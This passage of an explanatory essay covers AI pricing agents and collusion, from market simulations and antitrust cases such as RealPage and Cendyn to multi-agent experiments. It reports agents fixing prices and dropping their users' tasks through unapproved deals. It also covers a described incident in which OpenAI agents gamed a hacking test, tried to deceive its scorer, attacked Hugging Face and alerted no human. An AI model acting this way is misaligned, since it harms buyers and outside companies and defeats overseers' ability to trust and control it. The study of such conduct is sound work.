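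Keppo and colleagues are more optimistic than Lee about variety among agents, and recommend that policymakers encourage it. But the two papers tested different kinds of variety. Keppo and colleagues varied the agents' patience and access to data, which theory suggests should matter for collusion, and also the type of algorithm. Lee gave every seller the same goal and information and changed only the model. Variety of suppliers is probably not enough to prevent collusion if they all sell patient agents that can see each other's prices.

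The same model can compete or keep prices high, depending on how a firm sets it up. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer, so undercutting is much more tempting. When seven ordinary learning algorithms were run against each other, most combinations ended up near the competitive price. Two language-model agents kept prices high when they saw the prices of recent periods, including their rival's, and chose a new price each period. They moved towards competition when they instead received a summary of their own results every 25 periods and replied with a probability for each possible price. An authority that examined only the model and its prompt would miss this difference.

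### Who leads and who profits

A seller that brings prices up doesn't necessarily earn the most. In Lee's mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini did the most to keep prices high but earned the least of the three models that tended to settle. In the market with two sellers of each, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That six-cent difference was enough to give DeepSeek an index of 0.87 and Gemini one of 0.59. Economists have long described this pattern in human markets, where a price leader holds the price up and its followers sell more by charging slightly less.

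In Keppo and colleagues' markets, the larger model led on price. In the run they describe in detail, it kept its price steady until the smaller model followed, then settled at about 1.75 while the smaller one charged about 1.80. By the demand formula, the leader would earn more than the follower at those prices, roughly 0.34 per period compared with 0.30. In one of Bichler and colleagues' mixed markets, an agent also set a high price for its rival to follow, then occasionally cut its own price to win customers.

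In both Lee's markets and Keppo and colleagues' run, the seller that ended up a few cents cheaper earned the higher profit, although the results seem to disagree about whether leading on price is profitable. Lee's evidence is stronger because it comes from 20 runs for each pair of models, while Keppo and colleagues' comes from a single run. In Lee's markets, a regulator would find it hard to decide which seller to blame, because the one that kept the price high gained little from it and the one that gained most had mainly followed.

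The followers could stay cheaper because the leaders rarely punished them. In the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude responded to about half of new undercuts with a price cut in the next period. Later, Gemini did so 22% of the time and Claude 18%. Lee recorded undercuts as they happened, whereas Calvano and colleagues forced them. Still, the pattern suggests that economists who consider punishment essential to collusion would hesitate to call some of these markets collusive, even when four Claude sellers had captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly.

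### What a forced price cut can establish

In a simulated market, researchers write the demand formula and set the costs, so they know the competitive price and can tell when prices are too high. They can then force one agent to cut its price to see whether the agents respond to one another. Better versions of the test would also force price increases and calculate whether any plan for cheating would be profitable. The test also has to use agents that normally face each other, since they may behave quite differently against an unfamiliar agent.

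Real markets make both steps harder. Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts and competition authorities could obtain firms' pricing software and test it in a simulation of the industry. But an investigator who gets the costs wrong will also get the competitive price wrong, as with the product that sold for $8.75 in the second section. Costs also change, so a seller may cut its price because its supplies have become cheaper, and its rival may respond to compete. Calvano and colleagues did not include private cost changes, and they acknowledge that these would make it hard for sellers to tell an honest price cut from a breach.

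Even a perfect version of the test cannot show whether the agents' cooperation benefits or harms other people. Suppose an investigator runs it in the bay and forces fleet A to fill its nets for one season. If fleet B fills its nets the next season and both then return to small catches, the result is the same as for two shops that punish undercutting. The profit index is also the same, because each fleet earns 4 instead of 2. But in the bay, the town is better off when the threat of retaliation keeps catches small.

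## Where competition law draws the line

Unlike economists, judges in competition cases (antitrust cases, in American usage) first ask whether the rivals agreed to act together and, if so, what kind of agreement it was. In a plain price-fixing case, they never need to work out what the price should have been. This approach works fairly well for cartels and honest joint ventures, but badly for agents that separately learn to charge high prices, because those agents may never agree on anything.

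### Agreement and parallel conduct

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US statute from 1890, bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Every contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court limited the ban to unreasonable restraints. Anyone who sues under Section 1 must show that the defendants agreed and that their agreement restrained trade unreasonably, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit explains in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about hotel pricing software.

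The agreement can be unspoken, but there has to be a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Matching behaviour is not enough. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each owner knows the other would match a price cut within the hour. Neither cuts, and drivers pay more than they would under competition. The Third Circuit accepts that firms in a market with few sellers can keep prices high in this way without an agreement. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism or tacit collusion, and Section 1 does not prohibit it.

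The law tolerates this partly because judges would struggle to write an order against it. They can order two petrol station owners to stop talking to each other, but they can hardly order one to ignore a rival's price sign across the road. The alternative would be to set the price of petrol themselves.

Conspirators seldom leave a written record, so courts allow plaintiffs to prove an agreement indirectly. Plaintiffs must show parallel conduct together with "plus factors", further facts that make an agreement more likely. The Third Circuit lists three kinds: a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances. The first two often prove little when there are only a few sellers. Both station owners would like higher prices and have good reason not to start a price war, whether or not they have ever spoken.

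### Price fixing, joint projects and everything between

American courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide up customers as illegal *per se*, meaning automatically. The defendants cannot argue that the price was reasonable or that competition would have ruined them. The Supreme Court rejected the second argument when oil companies made it in 1940.

This rule settles which baseline to use. If the two shops argue that the alternative was a ruinous price war, the court will reject that defense, even if they are right. The rule will occasionally condemn an agreement that would have helped customers, but it spares courts from examining the same defense in every cartel case. It also doesn't require actual harm, because firms break it by agreeing on prices, whether or not they stick to the deal. Human sellers who did what *Colosseum* calls "collusion on paper" would already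 have broken the law.

Courts judge most other agreements case by case, under the "rule of reason". The person suing first shows that the agreement harmed competition in a particular market. The defendants can answer that it also helped competition, for example by making a better product possible. The person suing can then reply that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with a less restrictive agreement.

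Some joint projects need a restriction that would be illegal by itself. If the restriction is secondary to a legitimate project and reasonably necessary for it, lawyers call it an ancillary restraint, and courts apply the rule of reason. The Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a price in 1979. Thousands of composers had sold radio and television companies a single licence to play all their music, at a single price. This was literally price fixing, but no broadcaster could bargain with every composer, and no composer could have sold such a licence alone. The Court therefore refused to condemn the licence automatically. The two shops' high price, by contrast, does not help them make or sell anything they could not sell separately.

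The fishing fleets might do badly in an American court. They have agreed to produce less, and courts usually treat such an agreement between rivals much like price fixing. Although the town gains from the agreement, that gain is not a benefit to competition. The usual solution is for a public authority to set the catch limit, so that the fleets don't have to agree on one. Congress has also made exceptions, including a 1934 statute that lets fishermen form cooperatives and gives the government power to step in if they raise prices unduly.

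### The consumer's share in European law

The European Union's rule is more open about benefits. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union first bans agreements that restrict competition, then allows those that meet four conditions:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the resulting benefit.
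- Every restriction in it is indispensable to achieving that benefit.
- It does not let the firms eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

The firms have to prove all four conditions. The condition on consumers matters most here, because the firms cannot meet it by pointing to their own gains. Under the European Commission's guidance, the affected buyers must end up no worse off overall than they would have been without the agreement. The shops fail this condition, since nothing makes up for what their customers lose.

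In the bay, the fish wholesaler counts as a consumer, because the term covers businesses that buy the product as well as households. Whether small catches leave the wholesaler worse off depends on the weight given to later seasons, as the second section showed. The fleets could pass if that weight is high enough, but otherwise they fail unless other buyers gain enough to compensate. The law defines whose losses matter and compares them with a world without the agreement, but how far ahead to look remains a matter of judgement.

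The town's position is weaker, since people who visit its beach or work in its harbour may buy no fish from the bay. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between rivals, wider environmental benefits count only where the people who benefit overlap substantially with the buyers. In 1999, for example, the Commission allowed an agreement between washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, which raised the average price of a machine. It did so because buyers would save on electricity, and it estimated that the environmental benefit to society was more than seven times the extra purchase cost.

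The European test therefore considers some outsiders but not others. It is narrower than the definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, which lets an analyst name any losing party as the victim. The narrower test makes it harder to classify every useful agreement as collusion, but it may also miss harm to people who buy nothing from the colluders.

### How a pricing service can connect rivals

Competitors can also agree through somebody else. In a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, a supplier or adviser (the hub) deals separately with each competitor, and these dealings are the spokes. They amount to price fixing only if the competitors have also agreed with one another, which lawyers call the rim.

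Pricing software can act as the hub. Competing hotels each send the software their current bookings and prices, which their rivals could not otherwise see. The software combines the data and recommends a price to every hotel. If each hotel knows that the others supply the same kind of data and mostly accept the recommendations, it can raise its price with less fear that a rival will undercut it, even if the hotels' managers never speak to each other.

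The Third Circuit borrows a comparison from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the US Federal Trade Commission. If a man named Bob isn't allowed to collect every firm's confidential pricing plans and tell each firm what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either.

The International Center for Law & Economics, which filed a brief in the case, objected that this reasoning could catch harmless tools, such as spreadsheets with the same formula used by different petrol stations, or a forecasting program used by several manufacturers. The court replied that firms use such tools separately, whereas the hotels' software allegedly took in confidential data from each hotel and turned it into prices for all of them. That answer works well for a spreadsheet, but its implications are less clear for a language model that many sellers license and that gives them all similar advice without having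 seen any seller's private data.

### RealPage and the rent cases

The largest dispute over a shared pricing service concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US government and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage used landlords' confidential data on applications, signed leases, renewals and occupancy to recommend rents to competing landlords. The government also alleged that the landlords had agreed to align their pricing by using the software. RealPage and the landlords allegedly knew what the software was for and talked about a rising tide raising all ships. Some built-in rules, called "guardrails", overrode the model and tended to push rents up.

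RealPage settled in November 2025. The terms separate what the software uses when it recommends a rent from what its developers use to train it:

| Part of the system | Main rule in the settlement |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | No confidential data from competing properties, with narrow exceptions |
| Training the models | Confidential data only if at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
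| Local detail | Existing models may not learn patterns for areas smaller than a state |
| Overrides | RealPage may not hinder a landlord who rejects a recommendation |
| Limits on price changes | Equal for increases and decreases, and set by each landlord |

RealPage must also stop collecting confidential data through market surveys, and a monitor will oversee the company for three years. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. WSOC-TV, a local broadcaster, confirmed that North Carolina's own case was continuing.

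Renters brought a separate class action. On 15 October 2026 the court gave final approval to 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth $359.9 million, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the renters' law firms. The case continues against other defendants, according to Robins Kaplan's page of the same title.

The terms of these settlements show what the government thinks a lawful pricing service looks like, though the settlements do not establish that the software broke the law. The terms cut off the flow of rivals' current information and make it easier for a landlord to depart from the recommendation. They don't guarantee competitive rents, because landlords who use the same model, trained on the same historical data, may still react to public information in the same way.

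The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, one of the property managers, also addresses the choice of software. The company may not agree with another landlord, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular pricing product, but it may independently choose the same product as its rivals. The document excludes general-purpose spreadsheets, so the objection about petrol stations has had some effect, or the government at least shares the concern.

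### Why the two hotel cases came out differently

Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued over software from the same supplier, Cendyn. The Las Vegas guests lost their appeal in *Gibson v. Cendyn* in August 2025, and the Atlantic City guests won theirs in *Cornish-Adebiyi* on 29 July 2026.

| | *Gibson* | *Cornish-Adebiyi* |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Ninth Circuit | Third Circuit |
| Claim on appeal | Each hotel's licence with Cendyn restrained trade | The hotels agreed with one another through Cendyn |
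| Confidential data | No claim that the software pooled it | Hotels allegedly pooled it continuously |
| Result | Dismissal upheld | Dismissal reversed |
| Status | Over, since the Supreme Court declined to hear it in April 2026 | Returned to the trial court |

The Las Vegas guests originally also alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, but they did not pursue it on appeal. The Ninth Circuit therefore decided only whether the licences themselves restrained competition for hotel rooms, and held that they did not. Each hotel had bought a tool to help it set its own prices and could ignore the advice, and a company does not restrain trade merely by buying the same tool as its competitors.

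In the more detailed Atlantic City complaint, the plaintiffs alleged that the casino-hotels fed current prices and occupancy into the software and accepted its recommendations 90% of the time. Staff needed special permission to override a price, and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it did so. A senior Cendyn employee had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%.

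The trial judge had dismissed the case for lack of a rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves. She pointed out that the hotels had adopted the software at different times over fourteen years, that they kept the final say over prices, and that the complaint did not show how the software shared data. The Third Circuit disagreed on each point. It reasoned that the relevant conduct was the hotels' continuous use of the software after mid-2018, rather than when each one signed up. An agreement to follow recommended prices can be illegal even if the firms sometimes depart from them. And the guests could not be expected to describe how a secret program worked before they could obtain documents about it.

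The court relied most on the economics of casinos. Guests gamble, so an empty room costs a casino-hotel more than the room rate. The court reasoned that a hotel losing guests should have cut its rates unless it knew its rivals would not respond. It could "think of no other explanation" for the hotels' conduct than collusion.

Other explanations are possible. The software may have shown each hotel that it had been selling rooms too cheaply, in which case higher prices and more empty rooms would follow without any agreement. Pricing programs can also arrive at high prices independently, as they did in the previous section's simulations. One of the hotels, the Hard Rock, had rising occupancy and no clear trend in its prices. The ruling can still be right, because the court had to assume that the allegations were true and decide only whether a conspiracy was plausible. At trial, the guests will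 need better evidence. The German petrol study suggests one useful comparison, between adopters of the software that had local rivals and adopters that had none.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that a claim of an agreement among the software's users may survive if plaintiffs can allege that confidential data was pooled, and that courts dismiss it otherwise. *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) describes a potential conflict between the two appeal courts that the Supreme Court might have to resolve. The conflict looks smaller than the opposite results suggest, because the courts answered different questions about different allegations. But the Atlantic City trial judge had found the two complaints substantially similar, so part of the difference comes from how generously judges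 read a complaint.

### New laws in California and New York

In October 2025 the governors of California and New York signed laws on pricing software (Fortune, 2025). California's law applies to all industries and covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data, even public data, to influence prices. A firm breaks the law if it uses or distributes such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or if it coerces somebody into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. The law also makes it easier to bring a case, because the complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the firms acted independently.

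New York's law covers only residential rents but goes further. It applies to software that collects rental prices or similar information from several landlords, processes it and recommends terms. If a landlord knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on those recommendations, the law treats the landlord as having made an illegal agreement. A tenant does not have to prove that the landlords dealt with one another.

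Both laws target services that several firms share. If two shops each run their own agent and each agent only watches the other shop's public prices, neither law seems to apply.

### Agents that learn high prices separately

Suppose the two shops buy pricing agents from different suppliers. The agents exchange no messages and see no confidential data, but after some months both charge close to the monopoly price. The shops have no shared supplier to act as a hub and no agreement with each other to form a rim. A customer could show an American court only parallel conduct, and would therefore need plus factors, which are additional evidence pointing to an agreement.

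The usual plus factors work poorly for such agents. Both shops have a motive, as sellers always do. Conduct against self-interest is evidence of an agreement between people because a sensible manager would not do it alone, but agents quite often do. In Lee's experiment, four sellers running on GPT could not communicate, yet they charged more than a monopoly would have and earned less than competing sellers would have. The self-interest factor can also miss high prices. In the example from *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, the first seller had no better algorithm available and was plainly serving its own interest, while the buyer overpaid. The remaining factor, signs of a traditional conspiracy, is absent here.

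American courts could tolerate conscious parallelism partly because it is difficult for human rivals, who have to rely on what the Supreme Court has called "uncertain and ambiguous signals". Usually only a few large firms manage it. Software that checks every rival's price each minute removes much of that uncertainty, which weakens the case for tolerance. But an order against conscious parallelism is still difficult to write, because a judge cannot sensibly tell a shop to ignore prices that every customer can see.

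European law can also apply where firms have made no agreement. Article 102 of the Treaty bans abuse of a dominant position, and several independent firms can hold such a position together. EU judges set out the conditions for this in a 2002 merger case: the firms can monitor one another, they can deter any firm from departing from the shared policy, and neither customers nor new rivals can undermine it. These are close to the conditions for cooperation in a repeated game, so two patient pricing agents might meet them.

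The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102*, adopted on 3 September 2026, include a section on collective dominance based on tacit coordination. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* describes the chapter on this subject as expanded. The guidelines bind only the Commission, as the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* explains, though national courts may follow them.

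These guidelines offer the two shops' customers little help, however, because they concern conduct that shuts competitors out. That might include agents jointly driving a new seller from the market, but agents that merely keep prices high exclude nobody and might even attract new sellers. Article 102 also bans unfair prices, but that is a separate abuse the guidelines do not cover. To prove it, an authority has to say what a fair price would have been, a question competition lawyers usually try to avoid.

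### An agreement to slow down

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The case concerns companies and their leaders rather than AI agents, but it shows how the law handles a claimed public benefit.

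The subscribers first have to show that there was an agreement. When several executives say publicly that AI should slow down, that is parallel conduct, which does not by itself prove an agreement, since each may simply believe it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks. A company with a secret deal would be unlikely to ask openly for permission, although the request also shows that he saw a legal risk in such talks. American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules, so they can campaign for a compulsory slowdown even if the law bars them from arranging one among themselves.

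If the companies did agree, a court might not count the benefit to safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard the case of a professional society that barred engineers from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to weigh that argument, because Congress had already chosen competition and the rule of reason considers only effects on competition. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision may prevent courts from weighing safety against a loss of competition. Others think the rule of reason can handle genuine safety cooperation. Most of the experts opposed a special exemption but would welcome guidance from the authorities, and one warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. In September a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about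 possible collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

A lot depends on what the companies agree to do. A shared method for testing models could help customers compare products, and each company would still decide when to release its own. A promise to delay releases removes competition over when to release them.

The European conditions would give the companies a better chance to argue about safety, but probably not a better result. Subscribers would wait longer for improved models, but they would also be among the people protected from an accident. The companies would have to prove that the danger was large enough to justify the delay, that nothing less restrictive would work, and that real competition remained. Proving that competition remained would be difficult if every leading developer had joined.

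### What still works without intent

Some legal ideas transfer easily to agents because they don't depend on anyone's state of mind. Investigators can establish which data an agent received and whether any of it was a rival's confidential information. The RealPage settlement's distinction between using data to train a model and using it to make recommendations applies to almost any learned model. The European conditions on consumers and on indispensable restrictions can also be applied without proving intent. A designer could ask whether two cooperating agents leave their customers no worse off, and whether the agents could do the same job with more limited communication.

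The idea that competitors should remain "independent centers of decision-making", which the Third Circuit takes from a 1984 Supreme Court case, applies only partly to AI agents. It fits agents that belong to rival firms. But the same case held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other, because they are really one business. The same presumably holds for two agents that work for one company. Competition law therefore offers almost no guidance on a monitor that covers for another agent, or on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

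A meeting of minds is the hardest idea to apply. When agents write to each other, as the sellers in Anthropic's experiment did when they settled on price floors, a court could read the messages much as it reads emails between sales managers. Firms are usually responsible for what their representatives do on the job, and it would be odd if a firm could escape that responsibility by using software, although courts have yet to work out the details. When agents exchange no messages, the question of what they intended may have no answer.

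Courts could instead look at what the people behind the agents knew. The EU's Court of Justice moved toward this in a 2016 case about Lithuanian travel agencies that shared a booking system. The system's operator sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts and then built the cap into the software. The Court held that agencies which knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part, unless they had publicly distanced themselves, reported it to the authorities or shown otherwise that they had not gone along, for example by regularly giving larger discounts. A similar rule could apply to a shop owner who learns that the shop's agent and a rival's have stopped competing and leaves the agent running. Such a rule would go beyond present law where no one had proposed the high price, and a court would still have to decide what the owner should have done.

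## What language-model agents do when cooperation harms others

In a market experiment, cooperation between sellers nearly always costs buyers money, so the results cannot show how the same agents would behave if cooperation benefited outsiders. In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments where cooperation harmed outsiders together with experiments where it benefited them.

### Finding software flaws and fixing prices

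In one experiment, Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but all had the same prompt and shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, other agents each searched an assigned part of the code without any contact.

With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the agents on the forum found 266 flaws and the isolated agents found 21. These totals overstate the benefit of cooperation, because the forum group used 27 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and the isolated agents used 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the forum group found were also outside the core directories where the isolated agents had to look. Within those directories, the two methods needed a similar number of tokens per flaw.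 The forum group found 12 of the isolated agents' 21 flaws. Its agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

In the other experiment, three to eight agents sold goods in a Bertrand game, the textbook model of price competition. Each paid the same wholesale price, 10, and tried to maximise its own profit. In theory, undercutting should push prices down almost to 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niche. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

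Anthropic does not report how high the price floors were or how much buyers lost, so we can't compare the size of the harm with the size of the benefit. But both groups used similar skills to pursue the goals Anthropic had given them. They shared information, looked for ways to divide up the field and relied on one another. People who use the software gain if its maintainers repair the flaws, while buyers lose if sellers stop competing. Even the benefit of the flaw search depends on who gets the results, because a list of 266 unrepaired flaws would also be very useful to an attacker.

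The matching prices do not prove that the agents had an understanding, because agents that run on the same model often make the same choice independently. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. The sellers' prices matched to the penny, which suggests that they were at least watching the board, but some of the matching may come from similar reasoning. Similarity can also hurt the agents. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with messages, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their earnings.

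### Deals that leave principals out

Anthropic also tested agents whose instructions conflicted. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Many agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' work. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce.

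The truces were clearly better than sabotage, and in many of them the agents repaired the damage and asked a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The agent assigned to Rust had looked for a contest that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. Two of the three assignments went unfinished under a deal no user had approved. If collusion means abandoning an assigned role through dealings with other agents, this was collusion against the agents' own users, even though it ended a destructive conflict.

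### Offering agents an unfair advantage

The agents in Anthropic's pricing game were given a private channel. Zeng and Rudzicz tested whether agents would choose to acquire such an advantage in two four-player games. In *Liar's Bar*, a player puts one to three cards face down and claims that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and losing a challenge raises a player's risk of elimination. The other was *Cleanup*, the game about apples and a polluted river described in the second section.

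An agent could accept or refuse a tool, which was either a private channel to one other player or private strategic hints for itself and a partner. In *Liar's Bar*, the hints were to challenge the other players and not each other. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the others. There was no stated penalty for refusing, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also accepted.

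Ten of the twelve models in the main study accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The table gives the percentage of offers each model accepted, first for the channel and then for the hints. The neutral offer still described access as private and exclusive, but not as unfair. The ethical version included explicit concerns about using the tool.

| Model | Called unfair | Neutral | Ethical concerns raised |
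|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 81, 83 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 95, 100 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 62, 55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| Mixtral-8×7B, LLaMA-3-70B, LLaMA-3.1-70B | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0, 0 | 58, 90 | 0, 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100, 98 | 100, 100 | 0, 16 |
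| DeepSeek-R1 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 3, 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0, 0 | 100, 49 | 0, 0 |

When offers mentioned ethical concerns, the larger models accepted almost none, but three of the four smallest still accepted most. When the offers also warned of disqualification or lost points, those three accepted between 33% and 65% of offers. Oddly, the same warning raised Mixtral's acceptance of the hints from 0% to 52%.

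The two models that refused the unfair offer accepted many of the neutral ones. Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that a model may refuse a tool because of its description and still be willing to use what it provides. That seems right, although a model could reasonably see a private channel offered by the game's designer as part of the game if nobody calls it unfair. Zeng and Rudzicz also offered tools that every player could use. Qwen2.5-72B always accepted these, so it distinguished between fair and unfair offers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused even the fair tools, so its refusal of the unfair ones is weaker evidence that it cared about the other players.

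The agents' instructions also affected how some models behaved. Without the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the unfair hints only 14% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 24%. GPT-4.1 still always accepted the channel, and the eight models that Zeng and Rudzicz ran themselves behaved the same without the instruction as with it.

Newer models were no more consistent. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the unfair channel in 6% of trials but the unfair hints in 68%, while Claude Opus 5 always accepted the channel and never the hints. GPT-5.5 accepted the channel in 10% of trials and the hints in 28%, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused both. All four always accepted the neutral channel. When the prompt said that an outside evaluator could inspect the decision, GPT-5.6 Sol's acceptance of the unfair hints fell to 36%. These models can't sensibly be ranked by how readily they collude, because the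 order depends on the tool, the wording and whether the prompt mentions possible inspection.

One agent's refusal can prevent others from colluding. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner for the hints, and it turned them down. As a result, only 3% of the offers GPT-4.1 received and 5% of those DeepSeek-R1 received led to an alliance.

Zeng and Rudzicz studied play after adoption in only four small models, but the effect was large. In *Liar's Bar*, partners with a private channel challenged 31% of the claims they could, down from 98% without one. They bluffed only slightly more often, yet their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32. Nearly three-quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other.

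### From games to people

The losers in both games are other agents. *Liar's Bar* is a game about bluffing, and no person is harmed when an agent can't collect apples. A model that takes an unfair advantage in these games might still refuse to help defraud a pensioner.

Agents may also accept the unfair channel because they defer to whoever runs the game. When the offer no longer came from the game's designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 52%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell to zero. An agent at work could defer to an employer or another agent in the same way, but the experiment cannot show whether it would if the victim were a person.

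The games could also underestimate the danger, because in ordinary business a tool is seldom labeled unfair and an agent may never see the people it harms. The games do show that many models can form an alliance against others, and that a few words can change whether they do. A real case is better evidence of what agents do to people, even though nobody can control the conditions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

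In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of their behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. They warn that it may have made mistakes or judged the agents too charitably.

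OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. It intended each agent to work alone. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a code as proof. Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw gave no way in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

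On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a shared software service where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Roughly 95% of them ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

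Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the codes without breaking into anything. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code they had not obtained in the intended way, so hundreds of them tried to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its code, so the agents could have earned full marks by handing in the codes they already had.

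The attacking agents were fairly well organised. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and agents used shared signals to pause or veto one another's plans. Anthropic's agents had worked together in much the same way to look for flaws in open-source software. The attacking agents ran code in Hugging Face's production systems and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories.

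Some agents risked their own results for the group by running experiments that could end their run or make their task impossible to finish, so that others could learn from the outcome. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that its sacrifice "saves hundreds". Many volunteers expected to lose little because they thought they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the code too early. One agent with a very large remaining budget also hesitated, then wrote in its chain of thought (the reasoning a model produces before it acts), "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

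Once the attack on Hugging Face was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined it. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. It labelled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 25 as following an assignment. Only 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours. But agents throughout the incident shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some passed on their notes as their runs ended.

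Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined to take part because it judged that another agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious. OpenAI reports that others withdrew, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and added "We won't." Some agents objected only to certain actions. When one asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked machine, another vetoed the plan as manipulation of a real person, though it appears to be the agent that had found the stolen credentials used in the attack.

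No agent alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six briefly considered it. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. The agent that declined stayed out of the attack but did nothing to stop it.

### Which definitions count the attack as collusion

The attack had two victims, OpenAI and Hugging Face. The agents first wronged OpenAI, their principal, which wanted each of them to work alone on a test. They spoiled the test by sharing answers. They then attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

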